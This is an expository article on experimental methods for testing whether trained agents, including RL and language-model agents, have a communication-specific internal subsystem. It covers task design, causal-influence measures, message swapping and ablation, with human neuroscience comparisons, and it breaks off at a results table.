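# Experimental tests for a communication-specific subsystem inside a trained agent

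## What a communication-specific subsystem would be

A trained agent is a program that has learned to choose outputs in response to observations of its surroundings. It usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which outputs that lead to reward become more likely. Some trained agents can send messages to other agents as well as move about and handle objects. A communication-specific subsystem would be a part of such an agent that it needs for communicating in general but not for comparable behaviour that informs nobody. The agent may instead have no such part and choose its messages with the machinery it uses for everything else.

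Experimenters can test for a communication-specific subsystem in several ways. They can damage part of the network and see which behaviour disappears (ablation), or compare the internal activity behind messages with the activity behind actions. They can check whether practice at a communicative task helps the agent learn a non-communicative one faster. They can also measure how much of an input's effect on a message passes through a chosen component (causal mediation). All of these methods require a definition of such a subsystem, and the obvious definitions fail.

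### Where messages come from

Observations enter the agent's neural network as numbers. Each layer turns them into new numbers, called hidden activations, and a recurrent network also carries some of these forward from one moment to the next as memory. The network ends in a policy, which gives each available output a probability. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) divides these outputs into environment actions, which directly affect the world and the reward, and communication actions, which only appear in another agent's observations. The communication actions make up the message channel, whatever the agent ends up using them for.

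In one common design, a shared set of hidden layers, the trunk, feeds two small output layers, one for actions and one for messages. The foraging agents in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) use this design, with one recurrent network that summarises what the agent has observed and one learning rule that adjusts the action and message policies together. The agents in *SCoUT* (2026) have three output layers, one for the action, one for whether to send a message and one for who receives it. The message itself is a vector that the trunk has already computed. In CommNet, an early system that Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022) describe in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, each agent receives the average of the others' hidden layers, so the message is the sender's internal state.

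A designer can instead build a separate network for messages. *Reinforcement Networks* (2025) treats an agent's policy and its communication function as two decision problems, each with its own inputs and options. The two can be trained separately.

A language-model agent has neither arrangement. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and replies to the user, database queries and emails all leave through the same output. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between replying in text and calling a tool. They took pairs of prompts that differed in one verb ("write" a function, or "discuss" it) and averaged the difference in hidden activations over 300 pairs, which gave a single direction inside the model Qwen3-8B. Adding this direction made the model call a tool, and subtracting it made the model answer in text.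 The direction came from coding tasks, yet after rescaling it worked on every held-out prompt for web search, database queries and sending email. So it tracks the output's format and not its purpose, since it groups emails, which inform somebody, with database queries, which don't, and separates both from plain replies, which inform the user.

Such models do represent individual tools differently. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added the difference between two tools' average activations to a model's activations. This switched the model's call from one tool to the other in 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs, depending on the model. Neither study set out to test whether the tools that inform people share anything that the other tools lack.

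### Why a separate output layer proves little

An experiment by Lowe and colleagues suggests that a separate message layer is weak evidence of a communication-specific subsystem, even though the layer affects only messages. Two agents with the shared-trunk design played small payoff games, with fresh payoffs each round, and could exchange symbols before acting. The experimenters measured how much an agent's message revealed about its next action. In two-by-two games, this statistic was 0.202 when the message layer was trained and 0.171 when it was not trained at all. In eight-by-eight games, it was higher without training, at 0.686 against 0.541. The relation nearly vanished only when a separate network produced the messages, with a value of 0.028 in the two-by-two games.

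This happens because the action layer draws straight boundaries through the trunk's final activations, so training pushes apart the activations for situations that call for different actions. Another layer that draws straight boundaries through the same activations, even if those boundaries are random, will tend to give those situations different messages. The messages looked like announcements of a plan, but everything in the network that made them look that way had been trained to choose actions, and the partner's behaviour hardly depended on them.

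A message channel can also serve a purpose other than informing. In *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents*, Nunley (2026) used simulated evolution to produce pairs of agents that escape a predator in a grid world. Each agent had five interconnected hidden neurons driving two movement outputs and a call, and each heard its own calls. Of 112 agents with perfect survival, 22 called during the threat and depended on hearing themselves, so their calls partly served to keep them fleeing. When Nunley blocked agents from hearing their own calls, the survival score of these 22 fell from 1.0 to 0.40, while agents that called only after reaching safety still scored 0.90.

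The useful category is therefore the communicative act, an output whose usefulness to the agent depends on another agent taking information from it. This category includes some movements, such as pointing, and excludes some outputs on the message channel.

### Function, wiring and use

A "subsystem" can be defined by wiring or by function. Structural modularity concerns wiring, and its standard measure is Q, which *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies to networks trained by reinforcement learning. Q is the share of total connection strength that lies inside the proposed groups of units, minus the share that random wiring would put there. Functional modularity concerns what the parts do. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only one component of a system.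 Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, require a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A but not B, and damage to another impairs B but not A. This stricter criterion is the right one, because a unit can be active during a task that would go just as well without it.

The way a network is wired does not reliably show what its parts do. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built networks from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons, showed each module a different handwritten digit, and varied p, the fraction of possible connections present between the modules. For this layout, the modularity is Q = (1 − p) / [2(1 + p)], which cannot exceed 0.5. At Q = 0.4, with about one in nine of the possible cross-connections present, the modules were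 still only weakly specialised. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. A subsystem may also have no separate wiring, because it can be a set of directions in activation space that involve all the units. A candidate subsystem is therefore any set of units, components or directions that an experimenter suspects is specific to communication.

Being specialised for communication is also different from being used only for communication. *Allocating structure to function* quotes Barrett and Kurzban, who hold that a mental module evolved because of its effects on fitness, and that its restriction to one kind of input follows from that history. In a trained agent, training takes the place of evolution, so a part is specialised for communication if training shaped it as it did because of what it contributed to communicative acts. It is used only for communication if nothing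 else in the finished agent relies on it. A part can meet either condition without the other. The untrained message layer in the payoff games was used only for messages, but it wasn't specialised for anything because training hadn't shaped it. A part that training shaped for messaging might later help with route-finding too. "Communication-specific" is a claim about present use, which an ablation in the finished agent can test. Showing what a part is specialised for takes evidence about training as well.

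Finding a part that an agent needs to send messages doesn't show how it understands them, so sending and receiving have to be considered separately. The agents in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) have separate input and output stages for sending and for receiving, with a shared processor between them, so damage could remove either skill or both. Human brains look partly similar. *Playing Charades in the fMRI* scanned couples as they played and found that gesturing and guessing used highly overlapping areas, but the temporoparietal junction, a region linked to reading other people's intentions, was active only in the partner who watched.

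### Four rival accounts

A hypothetical agent in a grid world with a partner illustrates the alternatives. A goal lies in one of the four corners. Only the agent can see which one, and both earn a reward when the partner gets there. At each step the agent produces one of eight outputs: a move north, south, east or west, or one of four symbols, A to D, which the partner observes on the next step. The partner can send symbols back. One recurrent layer of 100 hidden units feeds all eight outputs. After training, each symbol corresponds to one corner. In some episodes the agent has no one to inform and instead walks to its own goal or enters a symbol on a keypad to open a door.

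This agent may contain a communication-specific subsystem. The best reason to expect one is that Béna and Goodman saw specialisation appear when the features of the sub-tasks varied independently and the network had too few neurons or connections for every part to do everything. Working out what information a partner lacks, and which signal would supply it, has little to do with steering round a wall, so a small network that had to do both might well use separate parts for each. This is an argument by analogy, since Béna and Goodman's networks classified digits and had no partner to inform.

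The agent may instead have a symbol-output subsystem, which serves the message channel whatever the channel is used for. The call-or-reply direction in Qwen3-8B is roughly this kind of mechanism. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that language models contain neurons selective for language, and that language tasks depend on them. This evidence is about language rather than communication, since such neurons could matter as much for a private note as for a letter. A channel's format stays the same across uses while its purpose varies, so format gives training a more regular pattern to build on.

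A partner-modelling subsystem would serve all dealings with other agents. To inform a partner well or keep out of its way, an agent needs some record of what the partner can do or where it is heading. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained plain recurrent agents to cook alongside partners of varying speed in the game Overcooked. Neither the design nor the reward called for a model of the partner, but linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to the hidden activations, recovered the partners' speeds. They did so best when the agent could decide which job the partner did. Messages also let an agent influence its partner, so communicating agents should face the same pressure to model their partners. However, a probe shows only that the information is present, not that a distinct part of the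 agent holds it. The human evidence is not encouraging either. In *Playing Charades in the fMRI*, the medial prefrontal area most closely associated with thinking about other minds stayed at baseline during both gesturing and guessing.

The simplest account, and perhaps the most likely for small agents, is that the same machinery chooses messages and other actions. The learning rule in *From Grunts to Lexicons* treats a message as one more output that affects reward, and Nunley's agents have only five neurons, which leaves little room for some to specialise in communication.

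In *Communicative knowledge pervasively influences sensorimotor computations*, Murillo Oosterwijk, de Boer and colleagues (2017) had thirteen volunteers point at tokens to help a teammate enter a code. In some trials a computer supposedly read the movement and displayed the answer; in others the teammate had to read the pointing directly. If communication only added a cue to a standard movement, the finger might linger but its path would stay the same. The finger lingered for 426 milliseconds when the teammate had to read the pointing, against 225 with the computer, but its path also changed. The end point shifted by 1.7 millimetres depending on which side the teammate sat, against 0.5 with the computer. This effect is tiny, but it counts against a sealed-off communication module in people. It does not exclude a communication-specific part that feeds into movement planning early on.

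If removing certain units from the grid-world agent stops it from telling its partner where the goal is, the accounts differ over which other abilities it should also lose.

| Behaviour of the agent | Communication-specific | Symbol output | Partner modelling | Shared machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emits a symbol to tell the partner the corner | lost | lost | lost | lost |
| Walks towards the corner to show the partner | lost | spared | lost | lost |
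| Enters a symbol at the keypad, alone | spared | lost | spared | lost |
| Steps out of the partner's way | spared | spared | lost | lost |
| Walks to its own goal, alone | spared | spared | spared | lost |

The top row alone can't distinguish between the accounts. Real agents may also combine them. For example, an agent whose partner model feeds a symbol-output stage would lose its messages if either were damaged, even though no part of it serves only communication.

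### How far experiments have got

No published study appears to have run several of these internal tests on one communicating agent. Lowe and colleagues came closest. They scrambled messages, changed the architecture, and probed and plotted the hidden layer, but they did not remove any internal part. Nunley disabled the agents' hearing, which is an input. The grid-world agents in *Learning Translations* (2024) had to combine communicative and individual skills, as a good test would require, but the ablations blocked messages and shared information rather than units inside the agents. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) intervenes on activity as it passes from one language model into another, so it examines the link between agents rather than the division of work inside one.

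Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, disrupted the components behind activity patterns shared by two interacting artificial agents, and the agents' social actions fell substantially. But social actions include more than messages, and the loss of a partner-modelling subsystem would produce the same drop. Evidence from inside language-model agents is even more limited. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), existing work covers only toy environments and static settings. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from experiments on related divisions, such as those between language and reasoning or between different cognitive tasks.

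## Tasks that separate communicating from acting

To test whether hidden units serve communication specifically, an experiment needs tasks in which the agent sometimes informs its partner by moving and sometimes emits symbols that inform nobody. Comparing ordinary messages with ordinary movements is not enough, because sending a symbol and taking a step differ in both purpose and output channel. Suppose an experimenter removes twenty hidden units from the grid-world agent, which then sends its partner the wrong symbols but still walks normally. Those units might serve communication, or they might control symbol output regardless of what the symbols are for.

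People use their hands both to pick up cups and to gesture. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* examines whether different systems control these two kinds of movement, or whether communication recombines general-purpose systems. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can design the tasks to test this.

### Five tasks for the grid-world agent

An experimenter could train the agent on these five tasks, mixed together. The success rates are invented, like the agent.

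| Task | Output | Informs the partner | Requires predicting the partner | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the partner by symbol | symbol | yes | yes | 90% |
| Inform the partner by movement | moves | yes | yes | 80% |
| Open a coded lock | symbol | no | no | 90% |
| Navigate alone | moves | no | no | 95% |
| Intercept the partner | moves | no | yes | 85% |

When the agent informs by symbol, the partner can't see the goal and must choose a corner from the symbol alone. A partner that guesses will be right 25 per cent of the time. When the agent informs by movement, the experimenter switches the symbols off and walls the agent into a small pen in the middle of the grid, where the partner can watch it. An agent that was free to walk to the goal might go there for reasons other than informing the partner. Inside the pen, a step towards the north-west corner earns nothing unless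 the partner reads it as a signal.

The lock and navigation tasks are control tasks that match a communicative task in inputs, outputs and difficulty, but the agent has nobody to inform. In the lock task, the agent sees one corner light up and enters that corner's symbol to open a door. In the navigation task, it walks to the lit corner. In the interception task, it has to step into the partner's path in time, but the partner can't see it, so the agent's movements can't inform the partner.

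The predictions of the four accounts are the same as before. Damage to a communication-specific subsystem should impair only the two informing tasks, while damage to a symbol-output subsystem should impair only the two symbol tasks. Damage to a partner model should impair both informing tasks and interception, and damage to shared machinery should impair all five tasks.

Interception is the only task that distinguishes a communication-specific subsystem from a partner model, so it has to require the agent to track what the partner knows. An agent could intercept a partner walking in a straight line by extending the line, without any record of the partner's knowledge. Damage to that record would then ruin performance on both informing tasks but spare interception, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the damaged part was specific to communication. In a better version, the experimenter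 moves the goal while the partner isn't looking. The partner heads for the old location, and the agent can intercept it only by keeping track of what the partner has seen.

If the same lit corner always requires the same symbol, a lookup from corner to symbol solves both the lock task and the informing task, and nothing in training favors a subsystem specific to communication. The design would then almost guarantee a result that supports the symbol-output account. To avoid this, each symbol could slightly reduce the agent's reward, and the partner could sometimes have seen the goal already, so that the agent has to work out whether the partner needs a symbol. The lock should then sometimes be open already, and the agent should have to remember this, so that both tasks require deciding whether to emit a symbol.

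A smaller precaution is to keep an idle partner in view during the lock and navigation tasks, so that units that merely detect a partner aren't mistaken for units that serve communication. Another is to match the tasks more closely in difficulty than in the table. General damage could show up first in informing by movement, which starts at 80 per cent, and barely affect navigation, which starts at 95. Lengthening the navigation route until the agent fails one time in five would equalize these starting scores, which is better than correcting the scores after an ablation.

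### A symbol from a partner or from a sign

Testing how the agent receives messages requires a separate pair of tasks. In one, a partner that knows where the goal is sends the agent a symbol. In the other, the agent finds the same symbol on a sign that is part of the environment. The symbol should reach the network through the same inputs in both tasks, and the experimenter should train the agent to the same success rate on each. Damage to a part that reads symbols should ruin performance on both tasks, while damage to a part that interprets other agents' communicative acts should ruin it only on the first.

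Here too, the agent needs a reason to treat the two sources differently. If both are always right, it can ignore where the symbol came from. One remedy is to make both wrong equally often, but for different reasons. The partner is wrong when the goal moved after the partner looked, and the sign is wrong when it has faded. The agent must then remember what the partner saw to know when to trust the partner. The comparison works only because nobody wrote the sign in the grid world. An everyday sign is itself a communicative act, because somebody wrote it for others to read.

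### The tasks for a language-model agent

Suppose a language-model agent finds that a test server is down. It can write a two-sentence note to a colleague who is about to use the server, save the same note in a private file, or call a tool that restarts the server. The note to the colleague corresponds to informing by symbol, the private file to the coded lock, and the tool call to navigating alone. For the other two tasks, the agent could move a card to "blocked" on a board that the colleague watches, or reserve a machine before the colleague's scheduled job can take it.

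The two notes should use the same command and layout, so that only the destination differs. Otherwise the comparison may detect a difference in format, like the direction that Gong and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. The agent also shouldn't be able to reopen the private file. A note that it reads later informs its future self. This isn't a communicative act, because no other agent is involved, but the same machinery might well produce both kinds of note.

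A harder problem is that a language model may write its private notes as though somebody will read them, because people wrote most of its training text for readers. The control task would then not be a control. An experimenter can check by changing what the colleague already knows. The note to the colleague should change, for instance by leaving out the server's name if the colleague has just mentioned it, and the private note should stay the same. If both notes change, or neither does, comparing them won't isolate communication.

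### Informing by movement in the Tacit Communication Game

Psychologists have long studied how people inform each other through movement. In *Neural Correlates of Intentional Communication*, Noordzij, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2010) define a communicative action as one designed to change an addressee's "cognitive environment", and an instrumental action as one designed to change the physical environment. Their experiments use the Tacit Communication Game, in which two players each control a simple shape on a three-by-three board. They have to put both shapes into a target arrangement that only one player, the communicator, can see. The communicator has to show the other player, the addressee, where to put their shape and which way to turn it, and can do so only by moving their own.

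*Conceptual Alignment* (Stolk, Verhagen and Toni) describes a typical round. The communicator plans for as long as necessary and then has five seconds to move. They move their shape to the addressee's target square, pause there, wiggle it to show the orientation, and continue to their own target. The addressee then moves, and both players see a tick or a cross. Other pairs settle on different codes, such as using the number of wiggles to give the number of clockwise turns, or leaving the square in the direction the addressee's triangle should point.

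The game matches communicative and instrumental moves closely because both occur in a single path, with the same shape and the same controls. Going to one's own target is instrumental, and pausing on the way there is communicative. Noordzij and colleagues scanned players' brains and found that the right posterior superior temporal sulcus, a region linked to working out intentions, responded both when communicators planned their moves and when addressees interpreted them. The response did not depend on what the players saw or how they moved. But a scan can't show whether people need the region to plan or interpret these moves.

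Stolk, Noordzij and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding communicative actions*, disrupted the region instead. They gave thirteen adults twenty minutes of repetitive magnetic stimulation, which temporarily dampens the cortex beneath the coil, and then showed them recordings of a communicator's moves. In some blocks, participants had to work out what the moves meant. In others, they saw the same moves but only had to report which square the shape had last visited twice. These tasks are very close to the receiving pair, because the input is the same but the reason for attending to it differs. Stimulation left overall performance unchanged on both tasks, but stimulating the temporal region reduced people's improvement at understanding the moves, while stimulating a motion-processing area disrupted their improvement at tracking. The experiment is small, but it gives a reason to score how quickly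 an agent adapts to a partner as well as how often it succeeds.

Artificial agents can play the game too. The University of Groningen's *Tacit Communication Game* is a web page with simulated players that differ in their ability to reason about what others know. *Expectation violations as an effective alternative to complex mentalizing in novel communication* models senders who build a path that reveals the receiver's hidden destination. As its title indicates, violating the receiver's expectations can work as well as complex reasoning about the receiver's mind. A trained agent that found this shortcut might inform by movement without much of a partner model. In that case, the prediction that informing and interception should fail together would no longer hold.

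The best evidence that agents can learn to inform through their moves comes from the card game Hanabi, which Lowe and colleagues list among the games in which deep reinforcement learning has led to communication. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They can only play a card, discard one or give one of a limited number of hints, so they can share information only through their moves. Hanabi isn't a pure case of informing through ordinary moves, because the rules include hints specifically to inform.

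Training the penned agent may be harder. It has no reason to step north-west until the partner responds to its steps, and the partner has no reason to watch until those steps carry information. The experimenter could start with a scripted partner that walks to whichever corner the agent is nearest, but should replace it later because, to the agent, a partner that always reacts to the same move in the same way is no different from a mechanical device such as a lock.

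### How prefrontal damage changes communication

Stolk, D'Imperio and colleagues (2015) used a simpler version of the game in *Altered Communicative Decisions following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. They compared eight people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with eight people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and fifteen healthy people. Each participant moved a bird around the board to show an addressee where an acorn lay. The acorn could be in any of fifteen places, so guessing would succeed 6.7 per cent of the time.

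Participants believed they were playing with an adult in some blocks and a five-year-old child in others. One member of the research team played both partners without knowing which one the participant had in mind, so only the participant's belief differed. Healthy people usually spend longer on the important square when they think they are helping a child.

The prefrontal patients communicated successfully in 66 per cent of rounds, against 55 per cent for the patients with other damage and 59 per cent for the healthy group, but the differences were not statistically significant. The prefrontal patients lingered a long time for both the child and the adult, while the other two groups lingered longer for the child. After a misunderstanding, the other groups emphasized the important square more, while the prefrontal patients slowed down without emphasizing it more. They still knew who the addressees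 were, since they put the child's age at about six and the adult's at about twenty-one.

Success rates alone would therefore not have revealed the deficit. The patients could still inform a partner, but they no longer adapted their communication to the particular partner. This is evidence against the idea that the damaged area is needed for communication in general. The patients seem instead to have lost their model of the partner, or the ability to use it. A later experiment makes the second possibility more likely. In *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, patients reasoned about an opponent's beliefs as well as other people did, but took longer to commit to a decision.

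The bird game had no separate instrumental task, so it can't show whether the patients would also have failed to adjust to a partner they only had to avoid. The interception task is meant to fill this gap. The experimenter should also measure whether the grid-world agent tailors its messages to its partner, for instance by pairing it with one partner that sees every symbol and another that misses half of them. An intact agent ought to repeat its messages for the second partner.

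### Signalling, listening and causal influence

All these comparisons assume that the agent informs its partner, which experimenters should check before removing any units. Lowe and colleagues divide this check into positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages statistically depend on what it observes or does. Its partner shows positive listening if at least one message makes it behave differently than it would with no message.

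A common measure of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its next action *a*:

SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of episodes in which the agent sends *m* and then does *a*. The score is zero when the message carries no information about the action. This score suits agents that announce their own plans. For the grid-world agent, the formula should use the corner that holds the goal instead of the action.

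To measure listening, the experimenter has to change the message and watch the other agent. Lowe and colleagues call their measure the causal influence of communication, or CIC. In each situation, the experimenter forces every possible message in turn and records the probability π(a | m) that the listener responds with action *a*. The measure is then the average, over situations, of

Σₘ Σₐ p(m) π(a | m) log [π(a | m) / p(a)]

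where p(m) is the sender's probability of choosing *m* in that situation and p(a) = Σₘ p(m) π(a | m). For example, suppose that two symbols are equally likely, and that the partner goes north nine times in ten after A and one time in ten after B, and otherwise south. The influence is 0.368 (with natural logarithms), out of a maximum of 0.693 for two equally likely symbols.

An experimenter has to measure a symbol's influence separately in each situation before averaging. Suppose the partner goes north after one symbol and south after the other when it starts on the left of the grid, and does the reverse when it starts on the right. If the experimenter pools the episodes first, north and south are equally common after each symbol, and the influence appears to be zero. Lowe and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier measure called instantaneous coordination, which pools episodes in this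 way.

The formula can also understate communication in a well-trained agent. If the sender always chooses the right symbol, then p(m) is 1 for that symbol and 0 for the others, so π(a | m) equals p(a) and the score is zero, even if the partner's actions depend strongly on the message. For the grid-world agent, the experimenter should avoid this by giving all four symbols equal weight.

Causal influence scores confirm that the agents in Lowe and colleagues' payoff games listened very little. The published scores have a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of messages, so only the excess over the floor matters. In games with four messages and two actions, the average score was 1.408, which is 0.022 above the floor of 1.386. The score was within 2 per cent of the floor in 89.3 per cent of these games and in 99.9 per cent of the largest games.

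The experimenters also trained agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. What these agents sent could not have helped anyone, yet in the smallest games their speaker consistency was 0.198, almost the same as with a working channel. Reward was also nearly the same, at 1.42 and 1.43. The agents had little use for messages because both could see all the payoffs, and classifiers predicted an agent's action about as well without its message as with it. When the payoffs never changed, the agents didn't signal at all. So the informing tasks need a goal that is hidden from the partner and changes between episodes.

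Experiments also need to test whether the agents do better because of what a message conveys. Listening alone doesn't make a message a communicative act, because the partner might react to it in a way that doesn't help the sender.

### Why team success is a poor readout

Experimenters often answer that question by blocking the messages and seeing whether the team does worse. In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a six-by-six grid. At every step, each agent sent the other a single 0 or 1. After training, the experimenters replaced every message with 0, and success fell from 89.4 to 88.6 per cent. When the agents could see only nearby squares, the same replacement lowered it from 31.89 to 30.26 per cent.

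Hill and colleagues conclude that the agents actively used the messages. They also point out that one agent moved up 13.54 per cent of the time after receiving a 0 and 4.53 per cent after a 1. Neither this difference nor the fall from 89.4 to 88.6 is strong evidence. Both agents saw the whole grid, so the positions of the goals could have determined one agent's message and the other's movement even if the second agent ignored the message. The fall is so small that distinguishing it from chance would take about 12,000 independent test episodes in each condition.

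Even if the fall is real, its small size makes a communication-specific subsystem hard to detect. Silencing the channel altogether lowered the full-view team's success by 0.8 points. Destroying every unit that a sender uses to choose its messages would probably lower it about as little, and an experimenter who looked only at team success would conclude that those units did nothing for communication. The agents can succeed in other ways, such as by watching each other move, and this hides the loss of communication.

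A drop in team success can also mislead. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so setting messages to zero can make a listener fail even if the messages never contained anything useful. They recommend training separate teams from scratch with and without a channel. This comparison shows whether the channel helps, but not what a damaged sender has lost. To find that out, the experimenter should record the symbols the sender emits, check whether they match the goal, and deliver them to an undamaged partner that has stopped learning and so can't adapt to the damage.

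### Swapping messages instead of removing them

A message from another episode is a better replacement than a blank because it looks normal to the listener but has the wrong content. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), Zhang and Emu use this method on language models that send each other internal activity instead of text. They give the receiving model one of four things: the sender's message about the current question, its message about a different question, a message the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation, or nothing.

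Their audit makes five measurements. Positive signalling is whether the message reveals if the sender's answer is correct. Positive listening is how much the receiver's predictions change when it gets the current message instead of none. Causal influence is how much they change when it gets the current message instead of one about another question. The content-attributable gain is accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with the message about another question. The self-substitution gap is accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with the receiver's own message.

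The total effect of a channel on accuracy then splits exactly into two parts. If U is accuracy, then

U(current) − U(none) = [U(other) − U(none)] + [U(current) − U(other)]

The first bracket is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the gain attributable to the message's content. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, receiving a message lowered the accuracy of the model Qwen3-4B by 6.17 percentage points, and having the right content recovered 5.17 points. Both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero, but they nearly cancelled, so the channel's net effect of −1.00 point looks like no communication at all.

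The pattern varied with the model and the task. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the total gain on GSM8K was 1.67 points. Receiving any message added 3.96 points and the message's content subtracted 2.29, although this result rests on only 60 problems. On the harder problems of MATH-500, Qwen3-4B gained 15.00 points, but it gained 8.33 points even when the message was about a different problem, so more than half of the gain did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem at hand.

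Another useful control is to give the receiver its own message. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did 2.00 points better with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could be chance. The content helped, but there is no sign that it had to come from the sender. Nunley's simulated animals, some of which called partly to keep themselves fleeing, raise the same issue in a much smaller network. On some tasks, the first word of the model's answer depended strongly on the message but accuracy did not improve, so sensitivity to a message wasn't a reliable guide to its usefulness.

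For the grid-world agent, the experimenter can replace the symbol with one from a randomly chosen episode, which will indicate the right corner a quarter of the time. If the partner follows symbols 90 per cent of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly, its success in episodes where it doesn't already know the goal should fall to 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.033, or 25 per cent. The symbol's content then accounts for 65 percentage points of the partner's success. When the agent informs by movement, replaying a movement from another episode should similarly lower success by 55 points. Losses of that size are large enough to show the effects of damage to a candidate subsystem, whereas the loss in Hill and colleagues' full-view grid would have been 0.8 points.

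## Ablating units and components

With the five tasks ready, the experimenter can look for hidden units that matter only when the grid-world agent informs its partner, disable them, and see which tasks suffer. The usual way to choose such units is to compare their activity in two matched tasks. The experimenter records all 100 hidden units while the agent informs its partner by symbol and while it opens the coded lock, and then computes for each unit

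t = (mean₁ − mean₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here mean₁ and mean₂ are the unit's average activity in the two tasks, s₁² and s₂² are the variances, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of episodes. A large positive t means the unit is reliably more active when the agent has someone to inform. Neuroscientists call a contrast like this a localiser because they use it to find a brain area before they test it.

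The agent emits symbols in both tasks, so this contrast should exclude units that merely produce symbols. A second contrast, between informing by movement and navigating alone, should exclude units that merely produce moves. Units that score highly in both contrasts are the best candidates for a communication-specific subsystem. The experimenter should also contrast the lock with navigation and ablate the units this identifies, to test the symbol-output account separately.

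A unit can be active in a task without being necessary for it, so *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ranks neurons by a different score. The score is the change in a neuron's activity between two versions of a problem with different answers, multiplied by the gradient (how much the output would shift for a small change in that neuron). In the grid world, the two versions could have the goal in opposite corners. A unit whose activity changes by 4 but whose gradient is 0.01 scores 0.04. A unit that changes by only 0.5 with a gradient of 0.6 scores 0.3, so it is the better candidate.

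The experimenter then ablates the top 20 units and scores the agent on all five tasks, using episodes that were not used to choose the units. Reusing the recorded episodes would make units that ranked highly by chance look more important than they are.

Removing any 20 units does some damage, so the effect of removing the candidates has to be compared with the effect of removing other units. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared each group of neurons in image classifiers with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. A group that is no different from the random ones has a 1 in 20 chance of doing more harm than all 19 when removed. But choosing candidates by a contrast may favour more active units, and removing those may do more harm than removing less active ones, whatever their function. The experimenter therefore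 also needs a comparison set that matches the candidates in average activity and variability but shows no preference for informing. Both kinds of comparison set have to be tested on all five tasks, because if removing random sets also harms informing most, then informing is the most fragile task.

### What to put in a unit's place

To remove a unit, the experimenter replaces its activity with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that it can do damage unrelated to the unit's function. As with blank messages, the problem is unfamiliar input. If a unit's activity always lies between 4 and 6, for example, the rest of the network has never received a zero from it.

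Mean ablation overwrites each unit with its average over many episodes. This is gentler, but the average may still be a value the unit never takes, such as 5 for a unit that is always at 0 or 10. Resampled ablation avoids this by copying the unit's activity from another episode. The experimenter should copy all 20 units from the same episode, so that their values form a combination that occurs in practice.

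Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these methods on one scale. They take pairs of inputs that call for opposite answers. If a unit's activity is a on the current input and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2, then overwriting the unit with the value v gives it a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the unit unchanged. At 0 the unit no longer distinguishes the two inputs, and at −1 it carries the signal for the other input.

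A hidden unit might have an activity of 6 when the goal is in the north and 4 when it is in the south. In a northern episode, zeroing the unit gives a dose of λ = 2(5 − 0)/(4 − 6) = −5, so it signals "south" five times as strongly as in a real southern episode. In a southern episode, zeroing gives a dose of +5, which exaggerates the correct signal. The ablated agent might therefore fail in the north and do perfectly well in the south, although the experimenter meant to remove the information in both cases. Overwriting the unit with its average of 5 gives a dose of 0 in both cases. But if the average also covers navigation episodes in which the unit is less active, it could be 3, which would give doses of −2 and +2.

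With resampling, the choice of donor episode also determines what the experiment tests. Activity from another informing episode, with the goal in a different corner, replaces the information about the corner but keeps any signal indicating that the partner needs to be told. Activity from a lock episode with the goal in the same corner keeps the information about the corner but removes that signal. Either kind of information could belong to a communication-specific subsystem, so the experimenter should try both donors.

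### Reading the five scores

Suppose the experimenter ablates two candidate sets in turn and gets these success rates, in per cent.

| Task | Intact agent | First set ablated | Second set ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform the partner by symbol | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Inform the partner by movement | 80 | 42 | 78 |
| Open a coded lock | 90 | 88 | 47 |
| Navigate alone | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Intercept the partner | 85 | 83 | 83 |

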